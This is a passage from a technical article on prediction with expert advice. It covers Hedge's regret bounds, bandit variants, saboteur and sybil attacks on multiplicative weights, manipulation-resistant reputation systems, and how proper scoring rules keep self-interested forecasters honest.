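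With ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, the luckiest adviser beats T/2 by about 24 on average. No rule can therefore guarantee a regret below about 24, while Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 33.9. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) cites a lower bound of order √(T ln N) by Francesco Orabona and Dávid Pál that also holds for finite numbers of rounds.

The coin tosses are i.i.d., so regret can be almost as large as possible without an adversary, even when the data satisfy the assumption that worst-case analysis avoids. Haussler and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own lower bounds, that "the average case is almost as difficult as the worst case". In expectation, the aggregator in the coin game does no worse than any adviser chosen before the game, and its regret arises only because it is compared with the adviser that turns out to be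 best.

Letting advisers adapt their reports during the game adds surprisingly little to the worst-case regret. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compare the full game with an easier one in which the advisers fix all their reports before the first round and show them to the aggregator. With three advisers and four rounds, the smallest regret that a rule can guarantee is 1 in the easier game and 17/16 in the full one. In both games it approaches √((T ln N)/2) as the number of advisers N and the number of rounds T grow.

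*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) gives a simple, deterministic sequence on which Hedge's regret approaches its bound for any even number of advisers. For most of the game, the opponent splits the advisers into two teams and makes them lose in alternate rounds. The aggregator keeps moving weight to the team that is about to lose, which adds about η/8 per round to its regret. For the last T^(3/4) rounds, the opponent makes one adviser right and the others wrong, and the aggregator loses about (ln N)/η before it catches up. These two losses correspond to the two terms of the bound. With two advisers and 1,000 rounds, the regret is about 17, and the bound is 18.6. The best possible rule for two advisers, which Cover found, guarantees regret of at most about 12.6, so Hedge is not quite optimal for two advisers.

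The square root of T comes partly from how the rain game measures loss. Haussler and colleagues show that if the loss is the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, an algorithm related to Hedge keeps the regret below half of ln N, however long the game lasts. For ten advisers that is 1.15. Under squared loss, an aggregator can gain by compromising. If one adviser says 0 and the other says 1, an aggregator that says 0.5 loses 0.25, while the advisers lose 0.5 on average. With the plain distance, the aggregator would also lose 0.5.

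### When a worst-case guarantee also has a delta

When the aggregator picks advisers at random, Hedge's bound limits its expected loss, but its actual loss can be higher if the picks are unlucky. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for martingales, the actual total exceeds the sum of the expected losses by at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05 this is 38.7, so an aggregator with ten advisers has a regret of at most 72.6 with 95% confidence. The probability comes only from the aggregator's random picks, so the bound holds for any losses the opponent chooses, provided it chooses each round's losses before the aggregator picks.

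Bandit feedback makes such a bound harder to prove, because the aggregator has to estimate the losses of the advisers it didn't follow. The Exp3 algorithm divides the observed loss by the probability of having picked that adviser, and uses zero as the estimate for all the others. If an adviser has a 10% chance of being picked and a loss of 0.5, the estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 0.5. Running Hedge on these estimates gives an expected regret of at most √(2TN ln N) against an oblivious adversary, or about 215 for ten advisers and 1,000 rounds.

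An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run. If an adviser's share has dropped to one in a million, a single pick can produce an estimate of a million. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that this variance is too large for a useful high-probability bound, and that a variant called Exp3.P fixes the problem with two changes. It reserves a small part of the probability for picking advisers uniformly at random, so no share gets too close to zero. It also raises every adviser's estimated gain slightly, with larger increases for advisers it rarely picks, so the estimates are unlikely to understate a good adviser's gain by much. With probability at least 1 − δ, Exp3.P's regret is at most 5.15√(TN ln(N/δ)), even if the opponent reacts to earlier picks.

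This bound is much weaker than the one with full feedback. For ten advisers and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the number of rounds until about round 1,400, so it is uninformative before then. After 100,000 rounds it is about 11,900, or 0.12 per round, while Hedge with full feedback has an expected regret of at most 339. Some of the difference is unavoidable. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that with bandit feedback every rule has a regret of at least √(TN)/20 on some data, and these data can again be i.i.d.

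An aggregator can do better when many advisers recommend from a short list of actions. If a thousand advisers choose among three treatments, one patient's result gives information about every adviser who recommended the treatment that patient received. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2010) introduced Exp4.P for this case. With K actions, its regret is at most 6√(KT ln(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, if one of the advisers recommends actions uniformly at random and ln(N/δ) is no more than KT. For a thousand advisers, three treatments, 100,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 10,300. Exp3.P, treating each adviser as a separate option, would have a bound of about 162,000, which is more than the number of patients.

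Beygelzimer and colleagues also show why a simpler rule fails. Suppose an aggregator drops clearly bad advisers and then chooses at random among the actions that the remaining advisers recommend. There are two actions, one always good and the other always bad. Each round, one adviser picked at random recommends the bad action and everyone else recommends the good one. Every adviser has an excellent record, so none gets dropped, yet the aggregator takes the bad action half the time because it gives the lone dissenter as much weight as all the others combined.

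*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) applies this theory to language models that may answer a question or say "I don't know". Its method needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user, who is modelled as an adversary, whereas earlier methods with guarantees assumed i.i.d. questions and needed the correct answers. The advisers are confidence thresholds for answering. Each user reaction reveals the loss of every threshold that would have led to the same response, so the expected regret is again of order √(T ln N), as with full feedback.

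### What the probability is over

A guarantee that holds "with 95% confidence" need not assume i.i.d. data, though people often suppose it does. Exp3.P and Exp4.P, for example, have high-probability guarantees without that assumption. What is random is a separate question from which data the guarantee covers.

| What is random | Data from one unchanging distribution | Every sequence, including a hostile one |
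|---|---|---|
| Nature's draw of the data | Error margins for ten advisers after 1,000 past rounds | No such bound, since it assumes no draw |
| The aggregator's own coins | Trying actions at random, then following the adviser with the best record (the draw of the data also counts towards δ) | Hedge with random picks, Exp3.P, Exp4.P, and a random audit of answers already handed over |

Hedge with averaging makes no random choices, so its guarantee needs no failure probability δ. The audit belongs in the bottom right-hand cell because only the auditor's choice of cases is random.

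For Exp4.P, Beygelzimer and colleagues define δ over both the rewards and the algorithm's choices so that the theorem also covers random rewards. If the rewards form a fixed sequence, δ depends only on the algorithm's own randomness. An adviser cannot invalidate that probability, so reducing δ does improve safety here, unlike in the top row.

### What "assumption-free" still assumes

Worst-case bounds make no assumption about how the advice and outcomes arise. They do rely on four other things, although writers often call them assumption-free.

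The bound requires losses to have a known limit. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026), which applies Hedge to trade between a buyer and a seller, allows gains from −1 to 1, and its proof adjusts for the wider scale. If the loss in a single round can be as large as M, the bound is M times as large. For ten advisers and 1,000 rounds in which one mistake can cost a million pounds, the bound is about 34 million pounds.

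The aggregator also has to learn the true losses. Hedge bounds regret on the losses it records, which may be wrong if an adviser can influence the record. For example, a mechanic who recommends a repair and then certifies that the car needed it will always have a perfect score. Each false entry can add at most 2 to the true regret, 1 by hiding the aggregator's loss and 1 by inventing a loss for the best adviser. Fifty false entries could therefore add 100, about three times the original bound for ten advisers and 1,000 rounds.

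The aggregator needs a finite pool of advisers, or at least one it can rank in advance. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives a version of Hedge with unequal starting weights. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on cover an infinite list of advisers, and the ln N in the bound becomes ln(1/w), where w is the best adviser's starting weight. If the best adviser is twentieth on the list, this term is about as large as it would be for a million equally weighted advisers.

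For some infinite pools of advisers, no method can prevent regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose each question is a number between 0 and 1, and each possible threshold has an adviser who says "yes" to numbers above it and "no" to the rest. In each round, the opponent picks the midpoint of the range of thresholds that have made no errors so far, then tosses a coin to decide the right answer. The aggregator is wrong half the time on average, but some thresholds still have no errors after any number of rounds, so its regret grows by an average of half a loss per round.

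Finally, the opponent must not be able to predict the aggregator's random choices. Papers differ on how much the opponent may know. In *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011), the adversary knows the algorithm "but not any random numbers". *Online Learning* (2019) lets it see past random choices but not the current one, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) has it fix all the losses in advance when the algorithm is randomised. The proof of Hedge's bound needs only that the current choice stay hidden, but even that condition can fail in practice. If an adviser can guess the seed of the aggregator's random number generator, the adviser knows every pick in advance, and the aggregator is no safer than a fixed rule, which an opponent can make wrong every time.

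## Saboteurs and fake identities

Hedge's regret bound holds even when an adviser is a saboteur, but it doesn't show what a saboteur would do. In 2020, two groups of researchers studied this by fixing the aggregator's rule and looking for the advice that would hurt it most.

### One honest adviser and one saboteur

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a game with two advisers and yes-or-no questions. The honest adviser is right with probability μ in each round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The saboteur knows the right answers, the honest adviser's accuracy and the aggregator's rule, and tries to maximize the aggregator's total loss.

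Both advisers start with the same weight, and the aggregator predicts the weighted average of their answers. After each round, it multiplies the weight of anyone who was wrong by a fixed penalty factor below 1. This is Hedge with a learning rate that never changes. A penalty factor of 0.5, for example, corresponds to a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69. If p is the saboteur's share of the weight, a round can go four ways:

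| Saboteur | Honest adviser | Aggregator's loss | Saboteur's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| lies | right | p | lower |
| lies | wrong | 1 | the same |
| tells the truth | right | 0 | the same |
| tells the truth | wrong | 1 − p | higher |

Etesami and colleagues prove that if the saboteur must commit to its whole sequence of lies and truths before the first round, lying every time is close to optimal. The best committed plan does more damage only by a fraction that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. With μ = 0.8 and a penalty factor of 0.5, the liar's share drops each time the honest adviser is right, from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5, 1/9 and so on. The aggregator loses each of these shares once, and they add up to about 1.26. Its expected loss over 1,000 rounds is therefore 201.3, compared with 200 if the saboteur were a second honest adviser with 80% accuracy. The average loss per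 round stays at 1 − μ, or 0.20.

A committed saboteur can do slightly better by mixing in some truths. For μ = 0.8, Etesami and colleagues suggest repeating one lie and four truths for the first half of the game, then lying throughout the second half. In simulated games of 10 to 26 rounds, plans of this kind came very close to the best committed plan. The extra damage grows at most in proportion to √(T ln T), so the extra damage per round also tends to zero as the game gets longer.

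Etesami and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights "is not very robust against malicious attacks", because a naive saboteur does almost as much harm as a sophisticated one. Their theorem supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because with either saboteur the aggregator loses hardly more than it would by following the honest adviser alone. A saboteur who doesn't know the right answers is even weaker. The paper shows that such a saboteur's best strategy against an arbitrary sequence of outcomes is to toss a coin every round.

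### A saboteur who adapts

In *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020), the saboteur chooses each answer after seeing everything that has happened so far. It lies while it holds half the weight. When a lie reduces its share to 1/3, it tells the truth until the honest adviser makes a mistake. That mistake raises the saboteur's share back to 1/2, and it starts lying again.

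With μ = 0.8 and a penalty factor of 0.5, the damage works out as follows:

1. At a share of 1/2, the saboteur lies. The aggregator loses 1 if the honest adviser is wrong and 1/2 if it is right, which averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.
2. At a share of 1/3, the saboteur tells the truth. The aggregator loses 2/3 if the honest adviser is wrong and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.133.
3. In the long run, the saboteur spends 20% of rounds at 1/2 and 80% at 1/3.
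4. The average loss is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.133, or about 0.227.

When the saboteur's share falls, the aggregator loses 1/2 in a round where the honest adviser loses nothing. When the share recovers, the aggregator loses 2/3 in a round where the honest adviser loses 1, which is 1/3 less. Over a full cycle, the aggregator therefore loses 1/6 more than the honest adviser. A cycle takes 6.25 rounds on average, 1.25 for the share to fall and 5 for it to recover, so the extra loss is about 0.027 per round.

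A committed saboteur can't use this strategy because it can't time its truthful advice to coincide with the honest adviser's mistakes. The gap between the two advisers' error counts fluctuates, and once it is wide, one more error barely changes either adviser's share. Errors then differ little in their effect, which leaves the saboteur little to exploit.

The adaptive saboteur lies in 20% of rounds, so it has the same error rate as the honest adviser, and comparing their records would give no reason to prefer either one.

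Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that the long-run average loss is at most 1 − μ², whatever the saboteur does and whatever the penalty factor. That limit is 0.36 here, but in this example no plan can achieve more than 0.227, because the saboteur gains share only by telling the truth while the honest adviser errs, and no round trip between neighbouring shares yields more than 1/6. The loss can get close to 0.36 only if the penalty is so harsh that one error moves the saboteur from almost all the weight to almost none, which requires unequal starting weights.

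A computer can find the saboteur's exact best plan for a game of fixed length. Etesami and colleagues point out that the shares depend only on the difference between the two error counts, so there are only 2k + 1 possible situations after k rounds, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially. They also simulated a saboteur facing four honest advisers. When all four were equally accurate, the saboteur did about as much damage as it did against one honest adviser with their combined weight.

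### Why the regret theorem survives

Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights "cannot resist" a malicious adviser. This is consistent with the regret theorem, which holds for every sequence of advice. For N advisers and a fixed learning rate η, the theorem's bound is (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the second term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. With two advisers and a penalty factor of 0.5, the bound is 1 + 0.087T. It therefore allows an extra loss of 0.087 per round, and the saboteur causes 0.027.

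The better-known bound, which grows only with √T, requires a learning rate suited to the length of the game, and a penalty factor of 0.5 is far too harsh for a long game. The paper's result is a fair warning against using one fixed penalty for years, but it does not extend to multiplicative weights in general.

Bayraktar and colleagues let the learning rate fall over time, setting it to √(8 ln 2/t) in round t, and prove that the average loss then returns to 1 − μ. By round 1,000, an error cuts an adviser's weight by only about 7%, so a saboteur with half the total weight drops to a share of 0.481. A round trip then gains the saboteur 0.019 instead of 0.167, and the gain keeps shrinking.

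The proof, though, reaches both limits without mentioning round trips. The lower limit holds because a saboteur who always lies makes the average loss at least 1 − μ. The upper limit follows from the worst-case theorem in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook, by which the aggregator loses at most 2√((T/2) ln 2) + √((ln 2)/8) more than the honest adviser. That is 37.5 over 1,000 rounds and about 1,178 over a million, or 0.0012 per round.

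The aggregator must apply the falling rate correctly. The textbook theorem assumes a rule that applies the current rate to each adviser's whole past loss. The formula that Bayraktar and colleagues print instead multiplies the previous weight by a penalty set at the current rate, so early errors keep their heavy penalties and late ones get light penalties. The theorem doesn't hold for that version, and a sleeper can exploit it. With μ = 0.8, a sleeper that tells the truth for the first 64% of the game and lies for the rest keeps most of the weight until roughly the last round. The aggregator loses almost nothing before the switch and almost everything after it, for an average loss of about 0.36. Under the textbook rule, the same sleeper loses its lead four fifths of the way through, and the average loss is 0.20.

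### A million fakes

One person can often open many accounts, and computer scientists call these fake identities "sybils". They achieve little against Hedge, because its bound depends on the number of advisers only through the logarithm. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound is 18.6 for two advisers and 83.1 for a million.

Suppose one adviser in a million is always right and the other 999,999 always lie. The liars begin with nearly all the weight, but each round of lies shrinks all their weights by the same factor. At the best learning rate for this game, about 0.33, the honest adviser holds most of the weight after 42 rounds, and the aggregator's total loss is also about 42. To double this time, an attacker would need a trillion accounts rather than two million.

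An aggregator that knows some of its advisers can do even better by using unequal starting weights. Suppose ten known advisers split half the starting weight equally and all strangers share the other half. The regret against the best known adviser over 1,000 rounds is then at most 38.7, however many strangers there are.

All this depends on shared outcomes. Everyone in the rain game sees the same weather, so the aggregator can use one day's weather to score a million forecasters without relying on anyone to report a loss. Online marketplaces lack shared outcomes and must rely on reported losses. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) gives the example of a site that learns to recommend merchants with good reviews, where a merchant pays people to write them. The regret bound then applies only to the reported losses, and honest customers suffer.

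### Pooling other people's experience

Suppose many users face similar decisions and share the same pool of advisers. In each round, one user makes a decision, sees how every adviser would have done, and posts the results on a public board. Honest users post the truth, and others may post anything. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives an algorithm for this case. With N advisers, U users and T rounds in all, the total regret of any group of honest users is at most of order √(T(ln N + U)). Adding fake users therefore raises the bound faster than adding fake advisers, because the number of advisers enters only through its logarithm.

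The algorithm lets advisers stay silent. For each user, every adviser has a small learning rule that decides whether to speak in that user's rounds, aiming to raise the adviser's weight. If a fake user keeps reporting that a good adviser was wrong, the adviser's rule learns to stay silent for that user, whose further false reports then can't lower the adviser's weight. This learning adds a little to the bound for each user, which is why the bound contains U.

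Pooling is still worthwhile. Suppose there are a million advisers and 2,000 users, half of them honest. Ignoring constant factors, a user who learns alone has a regret of about 3.7√k after k decisions. If the honest users could identify one another and pooled their reports, each would have a regret of about 0.12√k. Christiano's algorithm gives each about √k, so it recovers only part of the benefit.

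Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg studied a harder version of the problem in 2005, in which each user sees only the result of the option it chose. In their method, as Christiano describes it, a user learns either a good option or one other user to whom it can delegate its choices, and that user may delegate in turn. Their bounds are stronger than his for this problem, but they assume that every honest user gets the same expected loss from a given option at a given time.

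A dishonest merchant can easily break that assumption by treating customers differently. Christiano's dissertation shows that little of the guarantee remains without it. In his counterexample, a coin toss decides whether each option serves each new user well, so users learn nothing from one another's experience. After a number of rounds equal to half the number of users times the number of options, there is an honest group and an option that would never have failed any of its members. Yet the group's expected loss is proportional to the number of rounds, so users might as well each learn alone.

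### Favours among strangers

Users of a reputation system often have to decide whether to deal with the same people who advise them. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) illustrates this with favours. In each round, two users, Alice and Bob, meet at random. Alice can give up 1 unit of utility to do Bob a favour, which on average gives him slightly more than 1 unit. A community that always did favours would prosper, but it would also attract people who take favours and never return them.

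Detecting these people is hard because the benefit of a favour is random. Bob may get a lot or nothing. If he reports no benefit, Alice may have tried to help and failed, she may have only pretended to help, or he may be lying about what he received. One report is not enough to tell which happened, and in a large community the same two people rarely meet twice.

Christiano's protocol keeps a table with one entry for every pair of users, giving the probability that they should interact when they meet. It works like this:

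1. Every entry starts at 1, so everyone trusts everyone.
2. When two users meet, a public source of randomness decides whether they interact, using the probability in the table.
3. If they do, both announce their payoffs to the whole community. If their announcements break the rules, the protocol counts the interaction as the worst possible.
4. A learning algorithm uses the payoffs to propose which pairs should interact more and which less, and the table moves a small step in that direction.
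5. Each user also has a balance in an internal currency, which rises when they give more than they get and falls when they take more.

Every honest user runs a copy of this calculation, and the copies agree because all the inputs are public. With ordinary credits, honest users who ran out could no longer trade with each other, and attackers could cause this by hoarding credits. Christiano instead makes payoffs equal after adding the change in the logarithm of each user's balance. Each unit is worth more as a balance falls, so no balance reaches zero and the protocol never has to block honest users for lack of funds.

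The guarantee compares what a group of honest users earns with what its members would have earned by interacting only with each other. It holds for every such group at once, although the protocol never identifies who belongs to which group. The argument is by contradiction. If some group fell far short of this benchmark, a fixed shift toward more interaction inside the group and less with outsiders would have helped it a lot. But the learning algorithm has low regret against every fixed change of this kind, so no such change could have helped much, and no group can be far below its benchmark.

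"Honest" here only means following the protocol, so two groups with opposite tastes in films can both be honest, and each gets its own guarantee. Each guarantee is relative to the group's own benchmark, so a group whose members have little to offer each other gains little from the guarantee.

### What each dishonest user costs

If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the group's total shortfall is at most of order ∛(UT²) for U users and T rounds. With k rounds per user, this is U times k^(2/3), so each extra user adds a shortfall of order k^(2/3). Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee a total shortfall below order √(UT), or k^(1/2) per user. For 1,000 rounds per user, and leaving out constant factors, each dishonest user adds at most 100 to the honest users' combined shortfall, and no protocol could guarantee less than about 32.

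The lower bound uses the same trick as the proof that Hedge is nearly optimal, in which the forecasters toss coins. Each payoff is −1 or 1, decided by a fair coin toss, so every protocol earns zero on average. In hindsight, though, the members of some group will always happen to have done well with each other.

A million fakes add about 65 to Hedge's bound over 1,000 rounds, but in the favour game each fake adds separately to the bound. The aggregator can score an account without relying on it when outcomes are shared. When payoffs are private, someone has to deal with each stranger and bear the loss before anyone learns anything, and noisy payoffs mean doing this repeatedly.

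*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), the published version of the work, says that the protocol copes with "a supermajority of malicious users" and needs only a constant number of interactions per user. The number is constant in that it doesn't grow with the size of the community, but it can be enormous. Suppose one user in ten is honest, users are paired at random, and every meeting between honest users gives both of them the maximum payoff of 1. Even if the hidden constant in the bound is 1, the bound guarantees nothing until about 125,000 rounds per user. If half the users are honest, 8 rounds are enough. Using plausible figures for the favour game, Christiano estimated tens of thousands of interactions per user, which he thought a tighter analysis might cut to hundreds. The gap between the cube root and the square root was still open in his dissertation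 three years later.

### What the protocol takes for granted

The protocol needs verifiable identities, a way to broadcast messages to everyone, and a source of random numbers that nobody controls. Digital signatures and coin-flipping protocols can supply these, or a trusted central party can. Verifiable identities alone don't stop fakes, because signatures prove that two messages come from the same account but not that two accounts belong to different people.

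The two parties to an interaction must also expect equal payoffs or be able to pay each other to make up the difference, unless one of them is a passive resource such as a film. Interactions must happen one at a time, so that each report is available before the next pair meets. If many pairs interact at once, this protocol's shortfall grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

A more awkward assumption is that honest users stay honest even when they could gain by lying. Each user reports its own payoff and pays according to the report, so any user can gain in the short run by underreporting its payoff. Christiano shows that this is unavoidable, because an economics theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite rules out any protocol that both meets his guarantee and makes honesty everyone's best strategy.

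Another limitation is that the protocol helps a customer decide whether to deal with a given merchant, but not which of a hundred merchants is best.

### Limiting what fakes can do

A bound on the damage per fake identity gives little protection when fakes are easy to create. Christiano says his bounds are too loose to discourage an attacker who can create accounts in bulk.

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, cap the total damage that raters can do. They were concerned with sites like Digg, which ranked articles and where people had begun selling votes. Their "influence limiter" makes recommendations to one person and keeps an account for each rater. Whenever that person rates an item, the system checks whether each earlier rating had moved its prediction closer to the person's own rating or further away, and credits or debits the rater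 accordingly. It limits a rater's influence on the next item so that the most harm the rater could do is their net credit so far plus a small allowance, c/n. No rater can therefore do more than c/n of net harm, and n fakes together can do at most c.

As with Hedge, a sleeper can do little more than undo the good it has already done.

To limit the damage from fakes, the system largely ignores the early ratings of all newcomers, including genuine ones. Resnick and Sami find that the information lost from each genuine rater grows with the logarithm of n/c. Protecting against a million fakes instead of a thousand, with c = 10, makes that logarithm 2.5 times as large. They also prove that every system with the same protection must lose information at this rate in the worst case, so a system that could withstand unlimited fakes would have to ignore everyone. The loss is unavoidable because a well-informed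 rater looks like a lucky guesser until it has rated many items.

The method works because the same raters advise the same person many times, which does not happen in the favour game. It also counts only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker who uses one rating to distort how the system interprets later ones can therefore do harm that no account records. Resnick and Sami leave this attack as an open problem.

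Another defence is to make fake identities expensive. Christiano suggests that each newcomer could pay a deposit large enough to cover any damage they might do, and get it back if their interactions go well. He had not worked out whether such deposits could fully protect honest users, and his dissertation still lists the question as open.

The dissertation improves its bounds by using friendships between users. Getting a thousand honest people to befriend fake accounts is much harder than opening a thousand accounts. The improved bounds replace the fraction of dishonest users with the fraction of honest users' friendships that are with dishonest users, plus a term of about (ln d)/d if everyone has d friends. Suppose half of all accounts are fake, everyone has 150 friends, and 1% of honest users' friendships are with fakes. The value used in the bounds then falls from 0.5 to about 0.04, and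 opening more fake accounts doesn't raise it unless honest people befriend them.

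## Advisers who misreport to gain influence

An adviser can mislead without being hostile. A polling firm wants a high rating because clients look at ratings, so it may report whatever raises its rating instead of what it believes. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, had pollsters in mind because FiveThirtyEight published ratings of them. They also cite evidence that weather forecasters who serve the public tend to report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike being surprised by rain.

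Hedge's regret bound still holds when advisers misreport, but it limits regret only relative to their reports. Roughgarden and Schrijvers call guarantees of this kind "not immediately meaningful". They prefer to measure belief regret, the aggregator's total loss minus the total loss the best adviser would have had if it had reported its beliefs.

### Why a belief of 49% becomes a report of 0

Suppose the aggregator scores advisers by absolute loss, the distance between report and outcome, as in the rain game. An adviser thinks the chance of rain is 0.49. If it reports p, its expected loss is 0.49(1 − p) + 0.51p = 0.49 + 0.02p. This is lowest at p = 0, so the adviser reports that rain is impossible. In general, an adviser reports 0 if its belief is below one half and 1 if its belief is above one half.

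In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's example, a second adviser is certain of rain and reports 1. Honest reports would average 0.745, which favours rain. The actual reports average 0.5, which gives no indication of whether it will rain.

The damage can add up over many days. Suppose one adviser always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the weather each day is the opposite of what the adviser with more weight reports. On wet days the first adviser privately believed 0.49 and the second believed 1. On dry days the first believed 0 and the second believed 0.51. Over 1,000 days, each adviser's reports lose 500, while its beliefs would have lost only 255. Hedge loses about 509. Its regret is therefore about 9, within the bound of 18.6, but its belief regret is about 254 and grows in proportion to the number of days.

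This is a worst case, since near-even guesses do not normally all turn out wrong. If they came true as often as the adviser expected, exaggerating would slightly reduce its loss. But the aggregator cannot determine which case it is in. It can calculate its ordinary regret at the end of the year, but not its belief regret, because it never sees the beliefs, so it has to rely on a theorem about why advisers would be honest.

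### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if an adviser who reports its true belief can expect, by its own lights, to do at least as well as with any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Quadratic loss, the square of the distance between report and outcome, is strictly proper. For a belief b and a report p, the expected loss is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

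The adviser controls only the last term, which is zero when it tells the truth. Meteorologists call this scoring rule the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950.

There are many other proper rules. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes them geometrically. Any convex curve over the range of possible beliefs defines a proper rule, with the curve's height at each belief giving an honest adviser's expected score. Each report selects the tangent to the curve at that report, and the adviser's expected score is the height of that tangent at its true belief. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no lie has a higher expected score than the truth.

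Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each adviser wants to maximise its expected weight after each round, and that the aggregator multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the adviser's report and the outcome. Honesty is then always optimal if and only if that factor is a proper scoring rule. The same condition stops advisers from gaining by colluding, even if they can share weight among themselves, because their expected total weight is the sum of their individual expected weights. The usual rule multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss, so honesty is optimal when the loss is quadratic.

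Hedge gives advisers a slight incentive to misreport because its weights depend exponentially on the loss. With quadratic loss and a learning rate of 0.136, an adviser who believes an event has probability 0.8 maximises its expected weight by reporting 0.813. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) avoids such distortions simply by using only updates that are linear in the loss, so an adviser maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss.

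### The price under absolute loss

An aggregator can't always choose quadratic loss. FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss, and in other problems the situation determines the loss from an error. The aggregator can still use a proper rule to set the weights, but its own losses will then be on a different scale. Roughgarden and Schrijvers work out how much this mismatch adds to the aggregator's loss. The table gives the aggregator's long-run absolute loss as a multiple of the loss it would have had by following the best adviser's beliefs.

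| Advisers and weights | Fixed yes-or-no rule | Random choice or averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advisers, standard weights | at most 2 | at most 1 |
| Self-interested advisers, standard weights | can reach 4 | can reach 2 |
| Self-interested advisers, truthful weights | at most 2 + √2, about 3.41 | at most 2.62 |

The 3.41 comes from the spherical score, a proper rule. The 2.62 comes from the Brier score, with an aggregator that rounds its average to 0 or 1 when it is within 0.382 of either. Rounding is necessary because the Brier score barely penalises an adviser who is nearly certain and right. Without rounding, the aggregator could keep incurring small losses while the weights hardly changed.

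A multiple of 2.62 is a poor guarantee. If the best adviser's beliefs lose 200 over 1,000 rounds, the guarantee allows a loss of 524, but predicting 0.5 in every round would lose only 500.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that no natural rule can make belief regret per round approach zero under absolute loss. "Natural" covers every truthful rule that multiplies weights as described above. It also covers untruthful rules, including Hedge, if the adviser's best report changes continuously with its belief or doesn't always rise with it. The theorem doesn't cover rules under which the best report always rises with belief but sometimes jumps.

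Their proof for truthful rules relies on a fence-sitter. Here is a version with quadratic weights and three honest advisers:

1. For 800 rounds, the fence-sitter says 0.5, the second adviser says 0 and the third says 1. The weather goes against the aggregator, so the second and third advisers take turns being wrong.
2. Each of the three has now lost 400 in absolute terms. But the fence-sitter's quadratic loss is only 200, while the others' is 400, so the fence-sitter has the most weight.
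3. For 200 more rounds, the fence-sitter says 1, the second adviser says 0, the third says 0.5, and it stays dry. The fence-sitter's weight stays at least as large as the second adviser's throughout.
4. The aggregator's average is never on the right side of 0.5, so it loses at least 500 in all. The second adviser has lost 400.

The regret is at least 100 over 1,000 rounds, and repeating the pattern on a longer scale keeps it at a tenth of the rounds. Although no adviser lied, the aggregator loses because a strictly proper rule must reward an adviser for admitting that it doesn't know, and absolute loss does not.

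Truthful weights do much better on less adversarial data. Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten advisers who drifted between a well-informed state and a misinformed one. An aggregator with truthful weights lost about 1.02 times as much as the best adviser after 10,000 rounds, and about 1.003 times as much after 200,000. With standard weights and exaggerating advisers, the ratio was still 1.14 after 200,000 rounds. The data were artificial, but they suggest that getting honest reports matters more than the choice of proper rule, since several proper rules performed about equally well.

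### Competing for the next round

An adviser's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so a high weight gives it little influence if every other adviser's is higher. If the aggregator picks one adviser at random in proportion to weight, this share is also the adviser's chance of selection. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman et al., 2020) assumes that each adviser wants to maximise its chance of selection in the next round. The paper considers only proper losses, such as quadratic loss, so the result about absolute loss still holds.

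Quadratic loss alone no longer guarantees honesty when advisers want influence. Suppose two advisers have equal weights and the learning rate is 0.5. The first believes the chance of rain is 0.5 and knows that the second will report 1. A small gain in weight changes the first adviser's share most when the two weights are nearly equal. They are closer if it rains, because the second adviser then loses no weight, while on a dry day it loses half. The first adviser therefore cares slightly more about its score if it rains, and its best report is 0.514.

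*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the same distortion in a forecaster who discounts later payments and so gives one outcome extra weight. If she weights her score on that outcome by 1.1 and believes its probability is 0.5, she reports 0.524 under quadratic scoring.

The remedy of Freeman and colleagues is to treat each round as a bet. Every adviser stakes part of its current share and gets back more or less than it staked, depending on whether its loss was below or above the average, weighted by share. An adviser with share s and loss ℓ moves to

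s × (1 − η(ℓ − average loss)).

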